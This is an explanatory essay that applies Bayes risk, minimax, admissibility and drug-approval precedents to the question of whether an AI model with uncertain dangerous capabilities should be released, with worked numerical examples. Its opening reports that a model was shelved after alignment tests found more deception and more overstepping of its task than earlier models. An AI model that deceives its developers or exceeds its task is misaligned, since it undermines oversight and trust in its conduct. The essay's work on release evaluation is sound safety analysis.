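# Bayes risk and worst-case risk as criteria for releasing an AI model whose hazard is uncertain

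## The release decision as a statistical decision problem

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of the company's bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It showed more deception than earlier models and a greater tendency to overstep its task.

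Developers of large AI models face decisions of this kind before every release. They test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks, but the tests leave some uncertainty. Releasing a hazardous model may harm people, while withholding a safe one deprives users of a useful tool and the developer of income. Statistical decision theory, the branch of statistics that studies how to act on incomplete evidence, has two main criteria for choosing a plan. The first is to minimize the Bayes risk, which is the plan's expected loss averaged over the possible truths about the model, with each truth weighted by its probability. The second, called the minimax criterion, is to minimize the worst-case risk, which is the plan's expected loss under the possible truth where it does worst. The two criteria can lead to different plans for the same model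 and the same tests.

An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, illustrates this uncertainty. In August 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the company's safety framework, "critical" means roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't give a probability, since someone could honestly use it whether they thought the chance was 1% or 60%. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing, concluded that the model did reach the threshold, and released it in stages in September, keeping the strongest cyber capabilities for a small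 group of trusted testers.

### Hypotheses, actions and losses

The framework for this kind of problem comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald (1902–1950). Statisticians before him had worked on estimating an unknown quantity and testing a hypothesis as separate problems. Wald was the first to treat both formally as decisions under uncertainty, according to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008). He did so in a 1939 paper and gave the theory its general form in his 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds that the 1939 paper already contained all the main concepts, though not always under their present names.

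Wald also worked on a practical problem that closely resembles the release of an AI model. During the Second World War, he designed sampling plans for quality inspection. For example, an inspector has to accept or reject a batch of ammunition after testing a few items from it, and each test destroys the item. The inspector cannot be certain whether the batch is good or bad, but wants a good batch to be likely to pass and a bad one to be unlikely to pass.

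Wald's framework starts with a list of possible truths, which the decision maker has to write down before choosing anything. Here the list contains just two hazard hypotheses, to keep the arithmetic simple. The model is either "hazardous", meaning that it has the dangerous capability, or "acceptable", meaning that it does not. Real hazards come in degrees, and a fuller analysis would have many more hypotheses. Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that the theory covers "known unknowns", and that a possibility nobody listed does not affect the answer.

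The developer can release the model or withhold it. The theory allows more than two actions. *On the Principles of Statistical Inference* (Wald, 1942) gives the example of a manufacturer who must decide whether a product's quality is below a lower limit, above an upper limit or between the two. A staged release like that of GPT-6 Astra would be a third action for the developer. Two actions are enough to show the disagreement between the criteria.

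Then each combination of action and hypothesis needs a loss, a number for how bad that action is if that hypothesis is true. In the example that runs through the rest of this text, the losses are:

| | Model is acceptable | Model is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 |
| Withhold | 1 | 0 |

Releasing a hazardous model carries a loss of 100, withholding an acceptable one carries a loss of 1, and a right decision carries no loss, so the loss ratio, written L, is 100. The units are arbitrary, since multiplying every loss by the same positive number changes no comparison between plans. The loss of 100 is an average over what might happen after release, given that the model has the hazardous capability. Those outcomes range from nobody misusing the model to somebody misusing it and causing enormous damage.

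These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and they can't be calculated from the theory. Wald held that choosing the weight function, his name for the loss, is neither a mathematical nor a statistical question and depends on the purposes of the person deciding. He thought that in industrial production one could often state the loss in money. That looks much harder for an AI release, where a developer who counts only revenue and legal liability will write a different table from a regulator who counts harm to third parties. Decision theory gives no grounds for rejecting either table. Dominitz and Manski describe the choice of what to value as one that people make before they apply the theory.

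The list of hypotheses affects which actions seem worth considering. Suppose an overconfident developer lists only "acceptable". Releasing then has a loss of 0 and withholding a loss of 1, so withholding is worse under every hypothesis on the list. Adding the hypothesis "hazardous" makes withholding a serious option again. Dominitz and Manski point out that, in general, too short a list leads people to discard actions they should have kept, and that they keep actions they could have discarded when the list is unrealistically long.

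### Tests and decision rules

Before deciding, the developer in the running example runs three test campaigns. A campaign is one complete, independent attempt by testers to draw out the dangerous capability. It ends in either success, which is evidence that the model is hazardous, or failure. The elicitation rate, the probability that a campaign succeeds, is 0.9 if the model is hazardous and 0.1 if it is acceptable. If the model is hazardous, one campaign in ten therefore misses the capability, perhaps because the testers chose poor prompts or ran out of time. If it is acceptable, one in ten reports a capability the model lacks, perhaps because a grader mistook a plausible but useless answer for real help. These rates, like the losses, are illustrative.

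"Independent" means that once the hypothesis is fixed, the result of one campaign has no bearing on the chances of another. Under that assumption the number of successes carries all the relevant information, and it does not matter which of the three campaigns succeeded. The binomial formula gives the probabilities:

| Successful campaigns | Probability if acceptable | Probability if hazardous |
|---|---|---|
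| 0 | 0.729 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.729 |

A decision rule is a plan, fixed before testing, that states which results lead to release. Wald called it a "statistical decision function" because it assigns an action to every possible result. Two rules will come up repeatedly. Under the strict rule, the developer releases the model only if none of the three campaigns succeeds, and under the tolerant rule, if at most one succeeds. A developer might also release if at most two succeed, or ignore the tests and either always or never release.

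Evaluating whole plans takes into account how often the tests mislead, which matters even though the developer will see only one set of results and act once. The strength of a result as evidence depends on the test that produced it. Three failed campaigns are reassuring if a campaign would usually have succeeded against a hazardous model, but nearly worthless if it would usually have failed.

### Frequentist risk, Bayes risk and worst-case risk

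The frequentist risk of a decision rule under a hypothesis is the expected loss of following that rule if that hypothesis is true, averaged over the test results that could occur. Write θ for the hypothesis, δ for the rule, x for a possible test result, δ(x) for the action that the rule prescribes after x, and W for the loss. Then

R(θ, δ) = Σₓ P(x | θ) · W(θ, δ(x)).

The risk under a hypothesis is the sum, over all possible results, of each result's probability under that hypothesis times the loss from the action that would follow.

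Under the tolerant rule, the developer releases the model when the number of successes is 0 or 1. If the model is hazardous, releasing it is an error.

- The probability of no success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- The probability of exactly one success is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.027, where the 3 counts the campaigns that could be the successful one.
- The probability of release is therefore 0.001 + 0.027 = 0.028, and the probability of withholding is 0.972.
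- The frequentist risk is 0.028 × 100 + 0.972 × 0 = 2.8.

One can picture a thousand repetitions of the three campaigns on the same hazardous model. In about 28 of them the developer would release it, at a loss of 100 each time, and the average loss per repetition would be 2.8. If the model is acceptable, the tolerant rule leads to a mistake only when two or three campaigns succeed. That has probability 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028 and costs 1, so the frequentist risk is 0.028. The same steps give the figures for all five rules:

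| Decision rule | Frequentist risk if acceptable | Frequentist risk if hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 0 | 100 |
| Release if at most two campaigns succeed | 0.001 | 27.1 |
| Tolerant rule (at most one succeeds) | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| Strict rule (none succeeds) | 0.271 | 0.1 |
| Never release | 1 | 0 |

Frequentist risk is a property of a rule under a hypothesis, whereas "risk" in the everyday sense is the harm a model might do, or the chance of that harm. Frequentist risk also includes the loss from excess caution. Never releasing has a frequentist risk of 1 if the model is acceptable, even though a model that nobody can use cannot harm anyone. Nor does frequentist risk depend on the probability that the model is hazardous. The figure of 2.8 is conditional on a hazardous model, so it would be the same whether half of all new models were hazardous or one in a million.

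That probability enters with the Bayes risk. A prior is the probability given to each hazard hypothesis before the tests of this model are seen. If p is the prior probability that the model is hazardous, the Bayes risk of a rule is the average of its two frequentist risks with the prior as weights:

r(p, δ) = (1 − p) · R(acceptable, δ) + p · R(hazardous, δ).

For the tolerant rule and a prior of 0.1, the Bayes risk is 0.9 × 0.028 + 0.1 × 2.8, or about 0.305. The prior is an arbitrary value chosen for illustration, and changing it changes the Bayes risk even when the rule, tests and losses stay the same. With more than two hypotheses, the formula has one term for each.

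The worst-case risk of a rule needs no prior. It is the largest of the rule's frequentist risks over all the hypotheses considered:

M(δ) = max over θ of R(θ, δ).

The tolerant rule's worst-case risk M is 2.8, the larger of 0.028 and 2.8. A minimax rule makes M as small as possible. The worst hypothesis can be that the model is acceptable, as it is for the rule "never release", whose worst-case risk is 1. Worst-case risk assumes the worst hypothesis but still averages over test results. If it also assumed the worst results, the tests would make no difference and every rule that ever permits release would score 100, since even the strict rule has one chance in a thousand of letting a hazardous model through.

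Losses affect all three quantities, which separates Wald's approach from the hypothesis tests that most scientists learn. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) studies a medical problem of the same form, in which a clinician chooses between surveillance and aggressive treatment without knowing whether the patient will develop the disease. By convention, clinical trial researchers cap the probability of wrongly adopting the new treatment at 5% and accept a 10–20% probability of the opposite error. Manski objects that the theory of testing does not justify these figures or account for how much patients lose from each error. He recommends Wald's framework instead.

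The objection also applies to the running example. Before release, the developer must reject the hypothesis that the model is hazardous. The tolerant rule has a 2.8% chance of releasing a hazardous model and a 2.8% chance of withholding an acceptable one, so it passes the conventional standard comfortably. If the loss from releasing a hazardous model rises from 100 to 10,000, the error probabilities don't change and the rule still passes, but its frequentist risk under "hazardous" rises from 2.8 to 280. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered simplified losses of 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one, which reduce frequentist risk to the probability of error, and found them of considerable theoretical interest. In a release decision, these losses would treat a delayed product and a serious harm as equally bad.

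### Why no rule is best under both hypotheses

A developer can reject some decision rules without a view on how likely the hazard is. A rule is dominated, or inadmissible, if some other rule has a frequentist risk at least as low under every hypothesis and strictly lower under at least one. Suppose a developer runs all three campaigns but looks only at the first, releasing the model if that campaign fails. The frequentist risk of this rule is 0.1 if the model is acceptable and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if it is hazardous. The tolerant rule, which counts all three results, has risks of 0.028 and 2.8, so it dominates the rule that uses only the first.

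Wald explained admissibility in his lectures with two imaginary statisticians who test the same hypothesis on the same long series of samples, each by a different method, and then compare their records of errors. If one method has the better record whether the hypothesis is true or false, there is no reason to use the other. Wald's first principle was to choose an admissible decision rule, and he thought there could scarcely be any argument against it. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers today, provided that finding the dominated options requires no resources.

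This principle narrows the developer's choice to the five rules in the table. The count of successful campaigns can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a rule assigns release or withholding to each count, so there are sixteen possible rules. Under eleven of them, the developer would release the model after some number of successes but withhold it after a smaller number. Each of these is dominated by a rule in the table. For instance, releasing only after zero or two successes has a frequentist risk of 0.244 if the model is acceptable and 24.4 if it is hazardous, against 0.028 and 2.8 for the tolerant rule. None of the five rules in the table dominates another, because each successive rule has a higher risk if the model is acceptable and a lower risk if it is hazardous.

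This pattern arises because every count of successful campaigns from 0 to 3 can occur under either hypothesis. Whatever the tests showed, it would be best to release a model known to be acceptable and withhold one known to be hazardous, but no rule based on the count can match both plans. Tolerating one more successful campaign makes the developer more likely to release an acceptable model, but also more likely to release a hazardous one.

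Each step toward a more permissive rule adds more frequentist risk under "hazardous" for each unit it removes under "acceptable". Moving from "never release" to the strict rule lowers the risk under "acceptable" by 0.729 and raises the risk under "hazardous" by 0.1. Moving on to the tolerant rule lowers the first risk by another 0.243 and raises the second by 2.7, or about 11 units added for each unit removed. Tolerating a second success lowers the first by 0.027 and raises the second by 24.3, or 900 units added for each unit removed. Releasing regardless of the results lowers the first by only another 0.001 and raises the second by 72.9.

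Randomising does not remove the trade-off either. Wald's theory allows randomised rules, which leave part of the decision to chance. A developer who tosses a fair coin to choose between the strict and tolerant rules has frequentist risks of 0.1495 under one hypothesis and 1.45 under the other, each halfway between the risks of the two rules. This mixture is better than the strict rule under one hypothesis and worse under the other. No such mixture dominates any of the five rules.

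If the tests were perfect, with elicitation rates of 1 and 0, a developer following the strict rule would never make a mistake, so that rule would be best. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in a 1967 textbook that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". In their account, a decision maker first eliminates the dominated options and then has no uniquely optimal way to choose among the rest, only ways that are more or less reasonable.

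So the developer needs what Wald called a second principle. He compared two admissible rules, each with the lower risk under a different possible truth, and observed that a person's preference between them will probably follow that person's prior confidence in the two truths. Someone nearly certain that the model is acceptable will lean towards the tolerant rule, and someone with strong suspicions will lean towards the strict one. If one could express that confidence as a prior, Wald thought, it would be very reasonable to call "best" the rule that minimises the average risk weighted by that prior. He doubted that anyone could construct such a prior in a meaningful way, so he preferred to define the best rule as the one with the smallest maximum risk. But he told his audience that any definition of "best" would be to some extent arbitrary, and that rules that minimise an average "may be of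 special interest".

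## The case for averaging loss over a prior

Wald doubted that anyone could construct a meaningful prior, but a developer who has one can get a definite answer by minimising the Bayes risk. A Bayes rule is a decision rule with the lowest Bayes risk for a given prior.

The developer can find the rule with the lowest Bayes risk without comparing every rule. There are sixteen rules even with three campaigns, and the number grows very quickly with more detailed test results. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves that it is enough to wait for the test results, update the prior to a posterior, and take whichever action has the lower expected loss under that posterior. This works because the Bayes risk is a sum with one term for each possible result, and the action chosen after one result affects only that result's term, so minimizing each term separately minimizes the sum.

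### The posterior-odds threshold

Write q for the posterior probability that the model is hazardous. Releasing then has an expected loss of q × L, and withholding has an expected loss of (1 − q) × 1. Releasing is at least as good when qL ≤ 1 − q, or

q / (1 − q) ≤ 1/L.

The left side is the posterior odds of hazard. With L = 100, the developer should release the model when those odds are at most 1 to 100, which is a probability of at most 1/101, or just under 1%. Without tests, the posterior equals the prior, so the same threshold applies to the prior. A developer who cannot test the model should therefore withhold it even if they put the chance of hazard at only 2%.

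By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds of hazard equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the model is hazardous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. In the running example, each successful campaign multiplies the odds of hazard by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1) and each failed campaign divides them by 9. After one success and two failures, the combined likelihood ratio is 1/9.

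The strict and tolerant rules differ only after exactly one success, when the strict rule leads to withholding and the tolerant rule to release. The boundary between them is the prior at which the developer would be indifferent after that result:

- Release is at least as good if prior odds × 1/9 ≤ 1/100.
- The prior odds must therefore be at most 0.09.
- Odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of 0.09/1.09, or about 8.3%.

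The frequentist risks give the same figure. Compared with the strict rule, the tolerant rule saves 0.243 under "acceptable" and adds 2.7 under "hazardous", and these cancel in the Bayes risk when the odds of hazard are 0.243/2.7 = 0.09. The other three boundaries follow in the same way from the results 0, 2 and 3:

| Prior probability of hazard | Rule with the lowest Bayes risk |
|---|---|
| Above 87.9% | Never release |
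| 8.3% to 87.9% | Strict rule |
| 0.11% to 8.3% | Tolerant rule |
| 0.0014% to 0.11% | Release if at most two campaigns succeed |
| Below 0.0014% | Always release |

Some disagreements about the prior don't affect the decision. People who put the chance of hazard at 15% and 80% should both adopt the strict rule. A smaller disagreement, between 5% and 10%, does matter if one campaign succeeds. The first person's posterior is then about 0.6%, so they should release the model, while the second's is about 1.2%, so they should withhold it. If the prior is above 87.9% or below 0.0014%, no result of three campaigns could change the decision, so the developer gains nothing from running them for this purpose.

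### Savage's axioms

All this assumes that the developer ought to have a prior. The American statistician Leonard Savage argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone with coherent preferences already behaves as if they had one. An earlier theory, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumed objective probabilities and derived a person's utilities, the values they place on outcomes, from axioms about preference. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage's axioms yield both the probabilities and the utilities. This matters here because a developer cannot take the probability that a new model is hazardous as given, the way it could with the probability of rolling a six.

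Savage considered preferences between acts, where an act leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world. He proved that a person whose preferences satisfy his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, using a single set of probabilities that those preferences determine. If utility is the negative of loss, that person minimises expected loss over a prior. Six axioms suffice for this result when the number of possible consequences is finite, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* singles out two that bear on the release decision. One requires preferences to be transitive and complete, so that a person can rank any two acts. The other, the sure-thing principle, requires a person comparing two acts to ignore every state in which both have the same consequence.

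The worst-case criterion can violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose that two release plans have losses of 3 and 5 if the model is hazardous, and that both have a loss of 1 if it is acceptable. A developer who looks only at the worst case prefers the first plan. If the loss for an acceptable model rises to 10 under both plans, both have a worst case of 10 and the developer becomes indifferent, even though the first plan still has the lower loss if the model is hazardous. For a follower of Savage, this is a reason to reject the worst-case criterion. A defender of the criterion may instead reject the sure-thing principle, or deny that a developer who knows very little can rank every pair of plans.

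The theorem also leaves open what the probabilities mean. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* records the objection that a person's preferences may satisfy the axioms while being quite disconnected from the person's beliefs. It adds that the best explanation of such preferences still seems to be that the probabilities are real beliefs. But even real beliefs can be badly wrong. A developer who puts the chance of hazard at 0.001% and releases every model untested can satisfy the axioms as fully as one who puts it at 50%, so coherence is a fairly weak safeguard when other people bear the harm.

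### The complete class theorem

Wald's own mathematics supplies an argument that does not assume that anyone's preferences are coherent. It starts from admissibility, which hardly anybody disputes. According to the complete class theorem, which Rougier states for a finite list of hypotheses, the admissible rules are exactly those with the lowest Bayes risk under some prior that gives every hypothesis a positive probability. A developer who refuses to state a prior but avoids dominated rules therefore chooses a rule that somebody with a prior could have chosen. The argument considers only the losses that each rule leads to, which explains why the essay *Complete Class* presents the theorem as a "more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory" than the better-known axioms.

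The running example fits the theorem. Each of the five undominated rules is best for some range of priors, while none of the eleven dominated rules is best for any prior between 0 and 1. Tossing a coin to choose between the strict and tolerant rules is also admissible, but it is a Bayes rule only when the prior is at the 8.3% boundary.

Rougier proves the case of two hypotheses with a picture. Each rule is a point, with its frequentist risk under "acceptable" on the horizontal axis and its risk under "hazardous" on the vertical axis. Randomising between rules fills in the area that the points enclose, and the admissible rules lie along the lower-left edge of that area. Given a prior, all the points with the same Bayes risk lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the prior. If a line with that slope starts below the area and moves upwards, the first point it touches is the Bayes rule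 for that prior. Repeating this for every prior between 0 and 1 gives exactly the points on the lower-left edge.

*Statistical Decision Theory*, a set of lecture slides that shares Rougier's title, treats the slope of the edge as the relative "marginal cost" of reducing risk under one hypothesis rather than another. Moving from the strict to the tolerant rule adds about 11 units of risk under "hazardous" for each unit it saves under "acceptable", so the move is worthwhile only for someone who thinks "acceptable" is at least 11 times as probable as "hazardous".

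The example easily meets the theorem's conditions, with two hypotheses, four possible counts and no loss above 100. A fuller analysis, in which the hazard could take any value on a continuous scale, might not. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that the theorem needs strong assumptions about compactness and continuity when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Roughly, the possibilities must not extend without limit, and a small change in the hypothesis must not make the risk jump. Without those assumptions, some admissible rules are not Bayes rules for any prior. Wald responded by widening the definition to include rules that come as close as one likes to being Bayes rules, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) describes. A Bayes rule can also be inadmissible. If a prior gives some hypothesis a probability of zero,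 the losses under that hypothesis do not affect the Bayes risk, and another rule may dominate the one with the lowest Bayes risk.

Even where its conditions hold, the theorem gives no reason to prefer one prior to another. "Never release" and "always release" are both Bayes rules. According to the lecture slides, a minimax rule is also a Bayes rule, for the least favourable prior (the prior that makes the lowest achievable Bayes risk as high as possible). So the theorem cannot settle the dispute between the two criteria.

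Rougier also warns against assuming that an admissible rule is better than every inadmissible one. For example, the rule of looking only at the first campaign is inadmissible because the tolerant rule dominates it. Its frequentist risks are 0.1 and 10, so its Bayes risk is about 0.6 if the prior is 5%. Never releasing is admissible, but its Bayes risk under the same prior is 0.95. A developer with a badly mistaken prior can therefore choose an admissible rule and still do worse than someone using a crude rule and no prior.

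### The cost of needless withholding

A more practical argument is that averaging accounts for how often caution does harm. If 10 of 1,000 models are hazardous, so that a prior of 1% is correct, developers following the tolerant rule would on average withhold 28 acceptable models and release 0.28 hazardous ones. Under the strict rule, they would withhold 268 acceptable models and release 0.01 hazardous ones. The strict rule thus avoids 27 units of loss by preventing 0.27 hazardous releases, but adds about 240 units by withholding about 240 more acceptable models. The worst-case criterion also counts the loss from withholding an acceptable model, but it gives that loss no extra weight when nearly all models are acceptable.

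Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration puts far too much emphasis on errors of commission, such as approving a harmful drug, compared with errors of omission, such as keeping a useful drug off the market. The wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse, because patients injured by an approved drug can point to the drug, whereas patients who would have recovered with a rejected one seldom know it.

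AI developers may not share this bias. A company that withholds a model sees the lost revenue immediately, while much of the harm from misuse would fall on strangers. The argument seems to apply better to a regulator who can block releases, and who would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product.

### A precedent in drug approval

Drug regulators already face a decision of this form. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used real data to calculate how strong the evidence from a clinical trial should be for drugs against 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. The standard trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. They found that this standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where a chance of 23.9% to 27.8% minimized expected harm, and somewhat too lax for prostate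 cancer, where the chance that did so was 1.2% to 1.5%.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out the method in a working paper with the same title. They considered two hypotheses, as in the running example. Either the drug does nothing for the disease and has side effects, or it has a benefit of a fixed, modest size. Each has a prior probability of 50%. After the trial, a correct decision causes no loss, while approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one cause different losses. The trial also causes losses, because it exposes some patients to a drug that may not work and delays an effective drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo then looked for the number of patients and the approval threshold that together minimise the expected loss.

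They estimated the costs from a study of the US disease burden in 2010. For each disease, they added deaths to years lived with disability, which the study weights by severity, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gave a severity of 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same formula gave 0.07 for the adverse effects of medical treatment, which they used as the cost per patient of approving an ineffective drug.

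The equivalent of the loss ratio L is the harm of a wrong approval divided by the harm of a wrong rejection, which is about 0.1 for pancreatic cancer and 1.4 for prostate cancer. For patients with pancreatic cancer, missing an effective drug is about ten times as bad as taking a useless one, so the best trial in the 2015 analysis approves 27.9% of ineffective drugs in order to approve nearly 99% of effective ones.

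The result is sensitive to the prior. Raising the probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the optimal chance of approving an ineffective one from 27.9% to 51.2%. Montazerhodjat and Lo present this as a reason to use whatever the FDA already knows about a class of drugs. But the sensitivity is also a risk when the prior is uncertain, because a modest change in it nearly doubled the optimal error rate.

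The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, lists minimising expected loss as one way to set a trial's criterion for success. The loss may reflect safety as well as effectiveness, the seriousness of the disease, and the availability of other treatments.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Burden-of-disease statistics describe harm that has already happened to very large numbers of people, and nobody has a similar record for the misuse of advanced AI models. The stakes are more lopsided in the running example, which sets L at 100, whereas the equivalent of L across all 25 diseases runs from about 0.1 to 1.8. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that the harm from an error grows in proportion to the number of patients, but one person with a hazardous model might harm thousands of people who never used it. Statisticians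 can calculate the error rates of a trial with more than a thousand patients in each group fairly well, while the elicitation rates of 0.9 and 0.1 are assumptions. The drug analysis is good evidence that a single fixed standard of proof can be wasteful, but it provides no numbers that an AI developer could use.

### Who sets the loss ratio

The most obvious objection to the threshold of 1/L is that different people will choose different values of L. Suppose that the public's losses are those in the table, so that L = 100. The developer expects to bear only a tenth of the harm from a hazardous release, through lawsuits and lost reputation, and loses twice as much as the public does from withholding an acceptable model. Its losses are then 10 and 2, so its L is 5. Without tests, the developer would release at any probability of hazard up to 1/6, or about 17%, while the public would want it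 to release only up to 1%. With three campaigns and a prior of 10%, correctly applying the Bayes criterion would lead the developer to choose the tolerant rule and the public to choose the strict one.

A company can be more cautious than the people who would use its product. Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that people dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about an experimental drug's side effects than its manufacturer does, because the manufacturer's shareholders would pay for wrongful-death suits. They suggest that the FDA create an advisory board of patients, which could expand to include doctors, companies and policymakers, to put numbers on the two errors. The FDA alone would make the decision, so no single group could game the process.

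Companies can agree on a loss function in advance when the consequences are mostly their own. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes an example from experiments in Amazon's supply chain. Teams there used to judge each measure, such as revenue or customer experience, separately by its statistical significance, and often struggled to decide when a change improved one and worsened another. Under the new method, the people responsible state how much of one measure they would give up for another, and a system recommends launching the change or rolling it back, whichever has the lower expected loss. These measures all concern Amazon's own business, but many of the people an AI model could harm have no part in the decision to release it.

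Defenders of the Bayesian approach can reply that a developer who declines to choose L still acts as if it had some value. A developer with a prior of 5% who follows the tolerant rule, for example, is acting as if L were between about 2 and 171. Montazerhodjat and Lo use the same reasoning to work backwards from existing drug trials. They find that a conventional trial, with a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug and a 90% chance of approving an effective one, would be optimal only for a disease with a severity of about 0.02, milder than any of the 25 they studied. The worst-case criterion also needs a table of losses, so switching to it would not remove the dispute over them.

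This reply is right, but an outsider cannot infer L from a decision alone, because the threshold depends only on the odds of hazard multiplied by L. A company that releases a questionable model may have thought the hazard improbable, or it may have cared little about the harm. A regulator who wants to check the reasoning would need the company to state the odds and L separately, preferably before the tests.

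Writing down the prior and the test probabilities also helps if the stakes change later. Suppose the prior is 5% and one campaign succeeds, leaving odds of hazard of 1 to 171. The developer would release the model at L = 100. If the developer then learns that the potential harm is twice as great, L becomes 200 and the developer would withhold the model at the same odds, without repeating the tests. In conventional hypothesis testing, by contrast, the analyst must fix the permitted error rate before seeing the data. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, agree that Bayesian methods handle such changes "for free", but they say the "hefty price" is that the analyst can no longer guarantee a limit on false positives that holds whatever the prior.

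### Extreme losses with tiny probabilities

Very large values of L create a different difficulty. At L = 10,000, the no-test threshold falls from 1/101 to 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The decision without tests then depends on whether a developer's probability for an unfamiliar hazard is one in 5,000 or one in 20,000, which few people can say. Even three failed campaigns justify release only if the prior was below 6.8%, so a developer with a prior of 10%, who would have used the strict rule at L = 100, should never release at L = 10,000.

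The loss itself may rest on a guess of this kind, because it is an average over everything that might happen after a hazardous release. If one hazardous release in a million leads to a catastrophe with a loss of 10 billion units, the catastrophe adds 10,000 to the expected loss, a hundred times the original figure. If the chance is one in 100 million, it adds only 100. No existing evidence could distinguish between these two guesses. If a developer keeps adding outcomes whose losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the expected loss has no finite value and the criterion gives no answer. Rougier rules this out by assuming that losses are bounded.

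One could deliberately cap the loss assigned to any outcome. The choice of cap then largely determines the threshold, and it requires an ethical judgement about how bad the worst outcomes are. Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below a cutoff, but the result depends on how finely someone divides the danger into scenarios. A developer could split a 1% chance of misuse into a thousand scenarios of 0.001% each, and a cutoff of 0.01% would remove them all.

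A committed Bayesian may accept the demanding threshold. If releasing a hazardous model is 10,000 times as bad as withholding an acceptable one, then a 0.1% chance of hazard is too high. That seems correct when there is some evidence for the loss ratio L. It is much less persuasive when L is based on a speculative catastrophe, particularly since a withheld model might, with equally speculative probability, have prevented one, which makes both losses in the ratio guesses.

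Extreme losses have more influence under the worst-case criterion. At L = 10,000, the strict rule has a frequentist risk of 10 if the model is hazardous, while never releasing has a worst-case risk of 1, the lowest of the five rules. It remains the lowest whether the probability of hazard is 50% or one in a billion. Under the Bayes criterion, a low enough probability can still justify release if the developer has good grounds for the estimate.

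## The case for guarding against the worst hypothesis

In his 1950 book, Wald called minimax "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Manski (2020) quotes this passage in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, finds similar remarks in Wald's work from 1939 onwards and describes his defence of minimax as "timid".

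Wald also compared a statistical decision to a game against Nature, in which the experimenter chooses a rule and Nature chooses the truth. He admitted that Nature can hardly want to cause losses. But because the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature wanted to cause them. This is a weak argument by itself, since not knowing a choice is no evidence that it is hostile. People who misuse AI models are hostile, but they do not determine whether a particular model has a dangerous capability.

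A better argument is that any prior would be arbitrary when there is no evidence for it. Savage and the economist Milton Friedman held that people's choices reveal probabilities even for unfamiliar events. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, agrees that one can infer such probabilities from people's choices, but points out that one can also infer them from the choices of his two Labradors. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but hardly anyone would act on it.

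Giving every hypothesis the same probability does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how the developer divides the possibilities. If the hypotheses are "hazardous" and "acceptable", the probability of hazard is 50%, but splitting "acceptable" into "harmless" and "slightly risky" lowers it to a third.

### The minimax rule in the running example

Without tests, releasing has a worst-case risk of 100 and withholding has a worst-case risk of 1. A developer who follows minimax therefore withholds the model, whatever the prior. With three campaigns, the worst-case risks are:

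| Decision rule | Worst-case risk | Worst hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 100 | Hazardous |
| Release if at most two campaigns succeed | 27.1 | Hazardous |
| Tolerant rule | 2.8 | Hazardous |
| Strict rule | 0.271 | Acceptable |
| Never release | 1 | Acceptable |

Minimax still allows some releases, because the strict rule has the lowest worst-case risk and gives an acceptable model a 72.9% chance of passing. Even under that rule, the worst hypothesis is that the model is acceptable, because the developer's expected loss from needlessly withholding an acceptable model is greater than the expected loss from the rare release of a hazardous one.

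This result depends on the loss ratio L. The strict rule is the minimax choice among the five when L is between about 10 and 1,000. Below that range, the minimax choice is the tolerant rule, and above it, the developer should never release based on only three campaigns.

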